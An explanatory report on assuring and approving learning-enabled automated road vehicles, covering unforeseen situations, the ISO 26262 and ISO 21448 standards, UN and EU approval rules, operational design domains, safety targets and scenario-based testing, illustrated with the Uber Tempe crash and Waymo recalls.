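# Assuring learning-enabled road vehicles in an open world, and approving them for use

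## Learning-enabled vehicles, unforeseen situations and the two ways of admitting vehicles to the road

Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a product is acceptably safe, and giving others the means to check that confidence. A car maker needs it to decide whether to release a vehicle, and a public authority needs it to decide whether the vehicle may go on the road or stay there. Many vehicles now rely on models trained on recorded data, for example to recognise objects in camera images or to predict where another car is heading. A system with at least one such component is a *learning-enabled system*. Public roads are an *open world*, an environment whose possible situations nobody can list in advance.

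The difficulty is greatest for an *automated driving system* (ADS), hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a supervising driver. Its maker cannot provide a complete set of rules for the trained parts or a complete list of the situations the vehicle could encounter on the road.

### An object missing from the training data

Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up this problem in *DriveOSS*. They drove a car with six cameras and a lidar (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of measured points) through 52 scenes in sun, rain, snow and darkness. They trained models to give every lidar point one of 19 labels, such as car or road. The training scenes contained only things that fit those labels, while the test scenes, recorded on other routes, also contained ladders, cardboard boxes, office chairs and shopping carts. An ordinary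 model of this type can assign only those 19 labels, so it mislabels the points on a ladder. Yan and colleagues also tried scores that flag a point as unfamiliar, but still found that unseen objects "remain a major challenge".

Suppose the specification requires such a model to label every point with one of the 19 classes and to get a stated share right on test data from the same classes. The model can meet this requirement and still mislabel the ladder, because the requirement doesn't cover ladders. The error involves no software bug or hardware fault. An engineer who checks the software against its specification would approve it without learning whether the car will drive into a ladder.

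*DriveOSS* covers research models, not production vehicles. A wrong label also does not necessarily cause a crash. A car can brake for any solid object in its lane regardless of how the object is labelled, but whether it does depends on the rest of the system.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classed her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It tracked her until the collision but never predicted her path correctly, and the rest of the system did not make up for the error. Investigators found no defect in any of the car's major mechanical systems. According to the investigation, as quoted in Fortune (2019),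 the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The gap therefore lay in the design as a whole, and was not shown to lie in a training set. The crash also had human causes. The operator on board, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB faulted Uber's oversight of its operators.

A milder case shows how such a gap can affect a whole fleet. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo said its software may have mispredicted the motion of a towed vehicle that did not track behind the vehicle towing it. The company called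 the configuration exceptionally rare and updated all 444 affected cars. Rarity is less reassuring here than with human drivers, because cars in one fleet share their software and a second car is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

### What "learning-enabled" means

The term "learning-enabled" comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which was launching its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017 (Route Fifty, *Self-improvement for autonomous systems*, 2017). DARPA's programme page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behaviour rests on "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a "learning process" while operating in a dynamic and unstructured environment. A system with even one such component is learning-enabled. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), which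 the programme funded, defines these systems more briefly as those that embed software components based on machine learning.

DARPA objected that existing safety standards mostly presuppose a human operator, and that they assume a system stops learning once it is in use. It proposed *continual assurance*, in which the developer gives a provisional assurance at design time, then monitors, updates and re-evaluates it while the system operates. Asaadi and colleagues similarly point out that a safety argument accepted before deployment can become invalid when the system or its trained components change.

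Makers of road vehicles generally train their models in advance and keep them fixed, so the car does not learn while it drives. But they send improved versions to the fleet as software releases, sometimes every few weeks, and each release may contain retrained models whose behaviour differs in ways the maker did not intend. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) deals only with models trained beforehand and sets aside systems that go on learning in operation as a whole additional category of challenges.

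### Where the uncertainty comes from

A maker's first difficulty is that the specification is incomplete. Conventional engineering specifies what each component must do and then tests whether it does it, but nobody has fully specified what a pedestrian looks like or how a careful driver behaves at every junction. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, observes that established safety practice is restricted to deterministic systems in well-defined operating contexts, and that it usually keeps a human operator as the last resort. An ADS on a city street is not deterministic, its operating context is not well defined, and it has no human operator to fall back on.

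Training data partly replaces the missing specification. Instead of defining a pedestrian, the developer supplies many examples, but these are finite. *AD4AD* (2026), a comparison of eight methods for detecting anomalies on the road, describes the reliability of systems trained this way as limited by the distribution of their training data, while the space of possible road hazards is "virtually unbounded". More data extends this limit but does not remove it, and the size of a dataset indicates little about which situations it lacks.

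The environment also changes. New kinds of vehicle appear, road crews use different cones and signs, and a dataset that once represented traffic well becomes less representative within a few years. Nolte and colleagues therefore call for monitoring in the field. If evidence shows that an assumption made during development does not hold and that the maker has underestimated the risk, the maker must re-evaluate and update the system, and in severe cases ground the fleet until the problem is under control.

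Finally, trained models are hard to inspect. An engineer can read a hand-written braking rule line by line, but no one can tell from a large neural network's many interacting parameters why a given image led to a given output. Small differences in the input can also produce large differences in the output, so good results on a thousand test images are weaker evidence about the next image than they would be for a simple formula.

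Engineers disagree about how much of this to blame on machine learning. The safety researcher Philip Koopman says that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the development scheme in which every level of specification has a matching level of tests. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open world causes much of the problem, since any ADS has to deal with situations its developers did not foresee, however they built it. The Phoenix collisions support them, because a hand-written rule that towed vehicles follow the vehicle in front would have failed in the same way. The problems they regard as specific to trained models are uncertainty about whether the data suffices, the model's opacity and its sensitivity to small changes.

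The distinction helps an assessor see why it is not enough to examine only the neural network or only the driving behaviour. An assessor who looks only at the network will not discover that a requirement is missing, as it was in Tempe, and one who looks only at behaviour may approve a model that did well in tests for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Neither approach can remove all uncertainty, and Nolte and colleagues accept that the part due to the open world can never disappear. A maker therefore has to show only that the remaining risk is not *unreasonable*. Nolte and colleagues cite the definition in the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by valid societal or moral concepts.

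### Faults and insufficiencies: ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Two international standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and now in its second edition, from 2018, covers *functional safety*, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The maker asks what could happen if a function failed, and rates each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how well the people involved could control it. Together, these ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. Level D, the highest, requires the strictest development and the most protection against faults. A typical example of a malfunction is a memory error that commands full braking on a motorway. The standard also covers programming mistakes, since they too make a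 system depart from its intended behaviour.

In the case of the ladder, nothing departs from intended behaviour. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough, under the name *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. The specification may fall short because the designers left out a situation or chose the wrong response to it. Performance may fall short because a sensor or an algorithm cannot do what the specification assumes. The standard also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention. A shortcoming causes harm only when a *triggering condition* exposes it, such as low sun, an unusual load or a pedestrian in an unexpected place.

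A recent recall shows the difference. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected potentially untraversable water and proceeded at reduced speed, and it mentions no failed part. An analysis of component failures would not have revealed this inadequate response to a detected hazard. The cause is less clear in NHTSA's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers and attributes them to the way the system detected the object or the way it responded. An assessor would want to know which, because improving perception and improving the response are different repairs.

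The two standards complement each other, and a manufacturer needs both. Neither covers model training in much detail, but ISO/PAS 8800 adds AI-specific guidance on it.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios (described sequences of traffic events) by whether the maker knows of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| Area | Scenarios | What the maker does |
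|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Confirms by testing that the system handles them, and enlarges this area |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Improves the system or restricts its use until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Searches for them, and gathers evidence that those still undiscovered add little risk |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Moves them to area 1 as they come to light |

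The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. A maker can list the known hazardous scenarios in area 2, address them one by one and show an assessor the result. Because nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3, the maker has to search for them by analysis, simulation and driving, and then argue from what the search found, and how often, that little of area 3 remains. The area in which a scenario falls also depends on the system and its release, because a software change can make a harmless scenario hazardous.

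Waymo's difficulties with roadworks in 2026 show that discovering a hazardous scenario is only part of the task. In six events in Phoenix in April, its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. From then on, at the latest, Waymo knew of the hazard. It restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, distributed new software in June and began to resume service on 25 June. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that three Waymo cars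 later entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November because of "recurring incursions".

"Construction zone" may have been too broad a category. A planned, signposted ramp closure differs from a row of cones beside moving traffic, and a fix for one may do little for the other. A maker can therefore record a scenario as known and solved when most of its variants are still unexplored. An assessor can check for this by asking which variants the maker tested after the fix and seeing whether later incidents keep falling under the same heading.

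### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much the system must achieve on its own depends on who is driving. The usual scale, SAE J3016 from the engineering association SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no sustained automation) to Level 5. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both, while a human driver supervises and stays responsible. These two levels are *driver assistance*, however capable the system may seem.

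A system counts as an ADS from Level 3 upwards. At Level 3 the system drives and the human may look away, but has to take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4 the system brings the vehicle to a safe state by itself if it cannot continue. Both levels apply only within an *operational design domain*, the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions for which the maker designed the system. Level 5 would have no such limits. The levels describe how human and machine divide the work and do not rank systems by safety.

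The important boundary for assurance is between Levels 2 and 3. The maker of a driver assistance system can count on the supervising driver to catch some errors, but then has to show that drivers do catch them. The maker of an ADS has to show that the system copes without supervision or gives the human enough time to take over. The Tempe vehicle was an ADS under development, with an operator supervising it. When its software determined, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, the design relied on the operator to act.

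### Type approval and self-certification

The revised 1958 UN agreement on vehicle regulations (United Nations, 2016) describes the two main ways countries admit vehicles to the road.

Under *type approval* an authority decides before sale. Three parties take part:

- The maker submits a type of vehicle, system or part with its documents, and after approval certifies that every unit it produces matches the approved type.
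- A technical service, often a private testing organisation, carries out tests and inspections on the authority's behalf.
- The approval authority grants or refuses the approval and remains responsible for all aspects of it.

In the United Kingdom the authority is the Vehicle Certification Agency, and the EU member states have their own.

Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that its product complies, without any official check beforehand, and the authorities may test samples from the market. The United States uses this system. NHTSA sets federal safety standards, tests some vehicles, investigates complaints and crashes, and can order a recall. Its powers also cover safety defects that violate no standard. For example, each of the four Waymo filings cited above describes a defect, but none names a federal standard that the cars violated. States may add their own conditions for driverless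 operation, as California does. The NTSB criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused process for approving tests at the time of the Tempe crash.

The two arrangements have different weaknesses in dealing with unforeseen situations. An approval authority has to judge an ADS with little or no evidence from public service, and it judges one version of a product that will change. A regulator under self-certification can use evidence from the road, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk. In practice, each system uses elements of the other. Type approval increasingly includes duties to report on vehicles in service, and American states ask for permits in advance.

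### The UN agreements of 1958 and 1998

The division between the two arrangements also shapes the international rules. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries adopt *UN Regulations*, each with technical requirements, test methods and conditions for approval. A country that applies a regulation must accept approvals that other participating countries have granted under it, without further testing. One authority's approval therefore opens many markets to a product, even if the authority missed a fault. If approved products do not meet the technical requirements, the country that approved them has three months, with a possible extension of up to three more, to have the fault corrected or withdraw the approval. Other countries may prohibit their sale and use in the meantime.

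The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) creates weaker obligations. Its members adopt *global technical regulations* (GTRs) by consensus. A country that votes for a regulation must put it through its own rule-making process, but may decide not to adopt it if it gives its reasons. The agreement does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals, so it suits countries that use either type approval or self-certification. The EU and Japan belong to both agreements, while the United States belongs only to the 1998 one. The German car industry association VDA holds that self-certification bars the United States from the older agreement. However, the text of that agreement names self-certification as an alternative procedure for applying UN Regulations, although a member would still have to accept other countries'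 approvals.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the June 2026 adoption of the first global rules for ADS. The rules take two forms, UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement and GTR 26 under the 1998 Agreement, which share most of their technical requirements but differ in legal effect. As Inside Global Tech (2026) explained shortly before the vote, the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, whereas the GTR is a template with no force in the United States, China or Canada until each writes it into national rules.

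## Setting the operating conditions and the safety target

Before a maker can show that its system is safe, it has to define where and when the system will drive, called the operational design domain (ODD), and set a safety target for that domain. The maker turns the target into *acceptance criteria*, such as a maximum tolerable rate of injury crashes. It then uses these criteria to derive validation targets, which specify the amount and kind of evidence it has to collect. If the domain or the safety target is vague, later test results are hard to interpret because nobody can tell whether a given failure counts.

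### How makers describe an operational design domain

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives makers and authorities a common taxonomy for this description. It has three main branches:

- *Scenery* covers the fixed surroundings: zones, road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions, bridges and tunnels, and also temporary structures such as roadworks.
- *Environmental conditions* cover weather, particles in the air such as fog or smoke, light, and connectivity, meaning data links and satellite positioning.
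- *Dynamic elements* cover other traffic and the speed of the vehicle itself.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles, uses a similar division and adds operational constraints specific to the application. The manufacturer sets the limits of the operating conditions, and the vehicle must recognise listed conditions including rain, snow, fog, time of day, light intensity, lane markings and road category.

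A useful limit is measurable. A test engineer and an assessor interpret "light rain" differently, but if the limit is "up to 10 mm of rain per hour", both can check whether a test took place inside the domain. The vehicle also needs a way to check the limit.

A maker can also exclude difficult situations from the domain, but an exclusion helps only if the vehicle recognises the excluded condition in time. A rule against entering freeway construction zones would not have kept Waymo's cars out of them in Phoenix, because the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Some objects and events cannot sensibly be excluded from a domain that includes city streets. The European Commission's examples of what a maker should consider when it analyses its domain include pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which Uber's design left out, and shopping carts, which Yan and colleagues kept out of their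 training data.

### A sample domain and two gaps in it

The following domain is invented, for a driverless shuttle in a town.

| Attribute | Permitted | How the vehicle checks |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped streets in a marked area, no tunnels or level crossings | Map and position |
| Surface | Paved, with enough grip to brake at 4 m/s² or more | Wheel slip, temperature |
| Precipitation | Rain up to 10 mm per hour, no snow | Rain sensor, weather service |
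| Visibility | At least 40 m | Range at which sensors still detect known objects |
| Light | Daylight, or night with working street lamps | Light sensor, cameras |
| Traffic | Cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, no street markets | Cameras, lidar, town calendar |
| Connectivity | Working data link to the control centre | Link monitor |
| Vehicle speed | Up to 60 km/h | Wheel speed |

The first gap is that the table limits falling rain but omits standing water. After a cloudburst, the rain sensor can read zero while half a metre of water remains in an underpass, and the shuttle's own checks would still place it inside its domain. Waymo's flooded-road recall shows that this case is realistic. The maker could add a rule that forbids any unlisted condition. An assessor would then know how to read the document, but the shuttle could apply the rule only to conditions it can detect.

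The second gap comes from a combination of permitted conditions. Suppose an object stands in the lane and the shuttle, travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), covers 8.3 m in the half second before its brakes act. On a dry road, braking at 7 m/s², it needs another 20 m and stops after 28 m, well within the 40 m minimum visibility in the table. On the most slippery permitted surface, braking takes 35 m, for a total of 43 m. The shuttle can still stop in time in clear air, but in the densest permitted fog it detects the object at 40 m and hits it at about 18 km/h.

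Each limit is reasonable alone, so the fix is to add a condition. If visibility and grip are both poor, the shuttle may drive at no more than 50 km/h, from which it stops in 31 m. Finding such combinations is harder, because eight attributes form 56 groups of three, even before counting the different values each can take. The European Commission recommends that makers derive critical scenarios by combining attributes at their extreme values, without limiting themselves to values in recorded data. An assessor can pick a few combinations at the edges of the domain and ask for the calculation or the test.

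### Recognising the edge of the domain

Some limits of a vehicle's operational design domain are predictable, such as the end of the permitted area, which its map may show 800 m ahead. Others appear with little notice, such as a fog bank behind a hill. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the rule for automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, separates planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. The EU rules require the vehicle to anticipate when it will leave its domain and to bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches the boundary.

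Limits that depend on the vehicle's abilities need continuous measurement. Regulation 157 therefore distinguishes the top speed that the maker declares for optimum conditions from a lower *maximum operational speed*, which the system selects according to the current weather and the state of its sensors. Grip is harder to measure because there is little evidence of it until the vehicle brakes or steers hard. For each limit, an assessor should ask which sensor measures it, how large the error is, and whether the maker has set the working limit far enough inside the true one to allow for that error.

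A system can also stop needlessly because it wrongly detects that the vehicle has left its domain, for example when its position estimate drifts for a moment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds requirements for automated valet parking, allows the vehicle to continue once the system confirms that it is still inside. The same amendment requires a process for assessing planned changes to the domain during operation. A car park operator who moves a wall or repaints the lanes can make a correct description of the domain wrong, even if the vehicle hasn't changed.

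### Four safety targets

*Absence of unreasonable risk* is the most general target, and regulations define it differently. Under the EU regulation of 2022, risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations within the domain. UN Regulation 157 compares the system with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". For example, human drivers as a whole might cause ten injury crashes in a given number of hours, where careful drivers would cause six. A system that causes eight in the same number of hours would meet the EU definition but not the UN one. The definitions differ less in practice, because the EU also tells manufacturers to take account of data on careful drivers, where it exists, when they set acceptance criteria.

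The *competent and careful human driver* is sometimes the standard for judging unreasonable risk and sometimes a separate target. According to UN News, the 2026 UN rules require both that the system pose no unreasonable risk and that it perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Matching a competent driver takes more than beating the accident statistics, which include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It also requires judging what a careful driver would have done in a particular situation.

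A *better record than average drivers* needs no such judgement, but it does need a fair comparison. Human crash rates differ between motorways and town streets, and between dry afternoons and icy nights, so a system that drives only in good weather should have to beat human drivers in good weather. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out in its comments to NHTSA on the draft global rules that crash counts mean little without the distance driven.

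A *numerical rate* replaces the comparison with a figure. The best-known one in European rules is in a footnote.

### The EU's indicative fatality rate

The binding text, point 7.1.1 of Annex II to the European Commission's 2022 regulation, requires the maker to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an example of "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" that "could be considered" when such systems come to market. The figure is based on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The maker may use other metrics and methods if it can demonstrate that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk, so missing the figure does not automatically break the rule. The March 2026 amendment left the figure unchanged.

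The EU's small-series scheme allows up to 1,500 registrations of one vehicle type a year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would accumulate about 5.5 million hours in a year and, at the indicative rate, cause roughly one death every two years. Test driving before launch can hardly demonstrate a rate that low.

The unit also affects how strict the target is. In ten million hours, a shuttle that averages 15 km/h covers 150 million km, while a truck that averages 80 km/h covers 800 million. The same hourly rate therefore allows the shuttle more than five times as many deaths per kilometre. Because the figure is "aggregated", it includes everyone who dies, inside or outside the vehicle.

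### Is this cut-in preventable?

Regulation 157 shows how regulators can express the standard of a careful driver as a calculation. A lane-keeping system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Annex 3 offers two simulated drivers as guidance on which collisions are preventable. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the system should too.

Take a car with the system active at 60 km/h. In the next lane another car, travelling at 40 km/h, moves across at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. Lanes are 3.5 m wide and both cars 1.9 m. The first model allows for normal wandering in the lane, so its clock starts when the other car is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. At that moment the gap between the cars is 9 m. They are closing at 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, so without braking they would meet in 1.6 seconds. The model treats anything below 2 seconds as dangerous, and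 the simulated driver reacts:

| Phase | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

The driver needs a gap of 10 m but has only 9 m, so the cars collide at a speed difference of about 14 km/h. The cut-in therefore counts as unpreventable, though it would have been preventable with a gap of 11 m.

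Under the second model in the same annex, however, the cut-in is preventable. This model represents a driver who anticipates, and the reaction time can start as soon as the other car moves sideways, when the gap is still 11.1 m. After 0.75 seconds the driver brakes at 4 m/s², which the annex calls comfortable, and harder if the gap becomes critical. Even the comfortable braking uses up less than 9 m of the gap.

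The EU rule for fully automated vehicles is also stricter than the first model here. The time is measured from a later point, when the other car is more than 30 cm inside the lane, but the rule assumes that the vehicle begins emergency braking within a tenth of a second. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, the vehicle must avoid the collision if more than 0.71 seconds remain at that point and the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. In the example, about 0.9 seconds remain, so the vehicle would have to avoid the collision.

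An assessor should therefore ask which model a maker used, and whether it chose the model before or after seeing the results. Regulation 157 requires a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid, including those the model classes as "unpreventable", and the annex expects automated systems to manage some cases that the simulated human cannot.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* reports that nobody had validated these two models of careful drivers against human behaviour in real critical events. The study applied both to 38 near-crashes recorded in ordinary driving. The models are conventions that regulators agreed on, and their precise numbers should not be mistaken for measurements of a good driver.

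### What each target can miss

Average safety can improve while one group becomes worse off. Suppose human drivers in a town kill six car occupants and four pedestrians over some period, and automated vehicles driving the same hours would kill two occupants and six pedestrians. Total deaths fall from ten to eight, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. A target for total deaths would allow this, whether it is set relative to average drivers or as a fixed rate. The obvious solution is to set a separate criterion for each group, though smaller groups have fewer events, which makes the statistics weaker. The European Commission partly addresses the problem with a behavioural rule that the system must not prioritise protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it.

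A driver model covers only the events that somebody modelled. Annex 3 has three: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane and revealing an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly. Its braking values assume full road grip unless the user adds other conditions. It doesn't cover a flooded road or a pickup towed backwards. In Lexploria's copy of the original Regulation 157, the careful-driver standard also applies to conditions that the surrounding rules on following distance and collisions leave unspecified. For those conditions, however, the standard is only a phrase that someone has to interpret.

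The main complaint about qualitative targets is that they leave the threshold to the assessor. For example, the draft global regulation required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Consumer Reports accepts the careful driver as a general concept but considers it insufficient without objective criteria for checking compliance. It also warned that, without independent review, a maker's safety argument could become a mere "documentation exercise". Authorities may also set different thresholds, and mutual recognition under the 1958 Agreement then extends the most lenient authority's approvals to other countries.

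### The case for qualitative targets in the 2026 UN rules

The drafters chose this approach deliberately. Their Japanese co-chair told the UN's vehicle forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

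Flexible rules make sense because they have to cover shuttles, trucks and private cars on very different roads, and one number or test list would suit few of them. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, praised the rules for being neutral about both technology and use. Sidley says the flexible text also lets countries with different approval systems apply it in their own way. With a fixed test, a maker can tune a system to pass the published cases and learn little about the unpublished ones, which is a particular problem for trained models. A mandatory fatality rate would encourage makers to calculate optimistically, because nobody can demonstrate that rate before launch.

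These arguments justify leaving the number out of the regulation, but the maker still needs one. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would have makers explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver level, with allowance for national differences, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Makers could use a simulated reference driver or an approach based on describing good driving behaviour. An assessor could then challenge the maker's threshold, even though the regulation does not set one.

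The shared guidance will largely determine whether authorities reach similar judgements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a text meant to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules. The guidance was still a draft when countries voted on the rules in June, and a restructured version was due in September.

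China is adding more fixed criteria at home. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, describes a mandatory national standard that was then awaiting official approval. The standard sets clearer safety baselines for each level of automation and introduces standardised test scenarios. A maker may therefore have to pass prescribed tests to sell in China and defend its own threshold to sell in Europe.

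## Testing against scenarios in simulation, on tracks and on roads

Once a maker has set the operating domain and acceptance criteria, it needs evidence that the system meets the criteria in that domain. Difficult situations are too rare on public roads to wait for, so engineers stage them. In *scenario-based testing*, they describe a traffic event, reproduce it in a simulator, on a closed track or on a road, and check the system's response against a criterion.

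### Collecting the scenarios

The European Commission distinguishes knowledge-based and data-based ways of finding scenarios. In the first, experts analyse hazards. In the second, engineers extract events from crash records or from recordings of ordinary driving. Hazard analysis can identify situations that nobody has recorded, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Crash records often have little detail about the seconds before a crash, and they don't show how often similar events ended without one. Recordings of ordinary driving show how often events occur, but they contain few crashes.

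*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes how to turn driving data into tests. Cars with sensors record traffic. Software tags activities such as braking or changing lanes, then extracts each stretch of data that matches a scenario category. It reduces each stretch to a few parameters, computes how often their values occur, and uses these statistics to generate test scenarios. Engineers run the tests and combine the results. After approval, data from vehicles in service reveals scenarios the engineers overlooked.

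The extraction step can fail without anyone noticing, because the software finds only predefined categories. It may record a pickup towed at an angle as an ordinary vehicle ahead, or leave it out of the database. One check is to measure how much of the recorded driving matched no category and review a sample of that unmatched driving.

Several organisations keep scenario catalogues, among them TNO's StreetWise and the Safety Pool database. Each typically covers a limited region and has its own format. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) reports that the EU project SUNRISE built a common interface for searching several catalogues at once, and that its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how complete the selected set of scenarios is. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, French transport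 ministry, 2023) recommends also including unsafe behaviour by other drivers, such as wrong-way driving, if it is reasonably foreseeable, but does not require the system to avoid every collision that results.

### The ISO 34502 procedure

The reference procedure for motorway-like roads is ISO 34502, an international standard that Japan formulated, according to METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), an announcement by its industry ministry. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) sets out this sequence:

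1. State the safety test objectives, for example that the system prevents any accident a competent and careful driver would prevent.
2. Specify the space of relevant scenarios.
3. Look for *risk factors*, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, and derive *critical scenarios*, which contain at least one.
4. Derive test scenarios that cover the relevant space.
5. Turn them into concrete tests and assign each to a simulator, a track or a road.
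6. Run the tests and evaluate the results together.

The standard's annexes group critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in traffic, perception or vehicle control. Examples would be a vehicle suddenly cutting in, low sun and a slippery bend, respectively.

This analysis starts from the road and leaves out most properties of the particular system. It covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not a trained model's difficulty in classifying an object it has detected. A regulator can therefore reuse one analysis for many products, but it will not reveal weaknesses specific to one neural network. Under the standard, a separate analysis of the system covers those weaknesses and can also produce test scenarios. If a maker's test list contains only traffic events from a shared catalogue, the maker has probably skipped that second analysis.

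### From a description to a runnable test

Engineers refine a scenario through three levels. The table shows them for the cut-in discussed under Regulation 157, with invented ranges.

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A slower car moves into the lane ahead |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges and frequencies | Own speed 40–60 km/h, other car 20–60 km/h, gap 5–40 m, sideways speed 0.3–1.8 m/s |
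| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 60 km/h, 40 km/h, 9 m, 1 m/s |

Most of the judgement is needed at the logical level. The European Commission requires makers to support their assumptions with evidence, such as data collection campaigns or crash research.

Testers can misjudge how often parameter values occur together if they ignore how the parameters depend on each other. Suppose 10% of cut-ins leave a gap under 10 m and 10% have a closing speed above 20 km/h. A tester who treats the two as independent will estimate that 1% of cut-ins have both. Drivers mostly avoid pulling out just ahead of a much faster car, so the true share may be 0.1%, and the tests would then overstate this danger tenfold. Assuming independence has the opposite effect for rain and poor visibility, understating the danger because the two tend to occur together.

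A maker with good estimates of how often each scenario occurs can turn test results into a risk estimate. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe multiplying each scenario's frequency by the probability of a crash in it and the severity of the harm, then adding up the products over the whole operating domain.

### Choosing test cases and measuring coverage

Even one logical scenario has too many variants to test. Six parameters with ten values each give a million concrete scenarios, and a failure can still occur at values between those chosen. *Parameter-space coverage* measures how densely the tests sample the parameters' ranges.

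*Combinatorial coverage* counts combinations of values instead. With four values for each of the eight attributes in the sample shuttle domain, there are 65,536 full combinations, but a few dozen tests can include every pair of values. The shuttle hit the object only when fog, low grip and a speed of 60 km/h came together, so a test set could include every pair and still not reveal the fault. Covering every group of three values would reveal it, but takes more tests.

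*ODD coverage* measures how much of the declared operating domain the tests have touched. The result depends on how the maker counts. For example, tests might cover the conditions in which the vehicle spends 98% of its driving hours, while much of the risk lies in the other 2%. The European Commission suggests that makers set minimum thresholds for several coverage measures. In *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Foretellix, which sells test software, interprets the new UN Regulation 185 as requiring coverage measures too. Its list of open questions includes how makers set targets for "reasonable" coverage of the domain.

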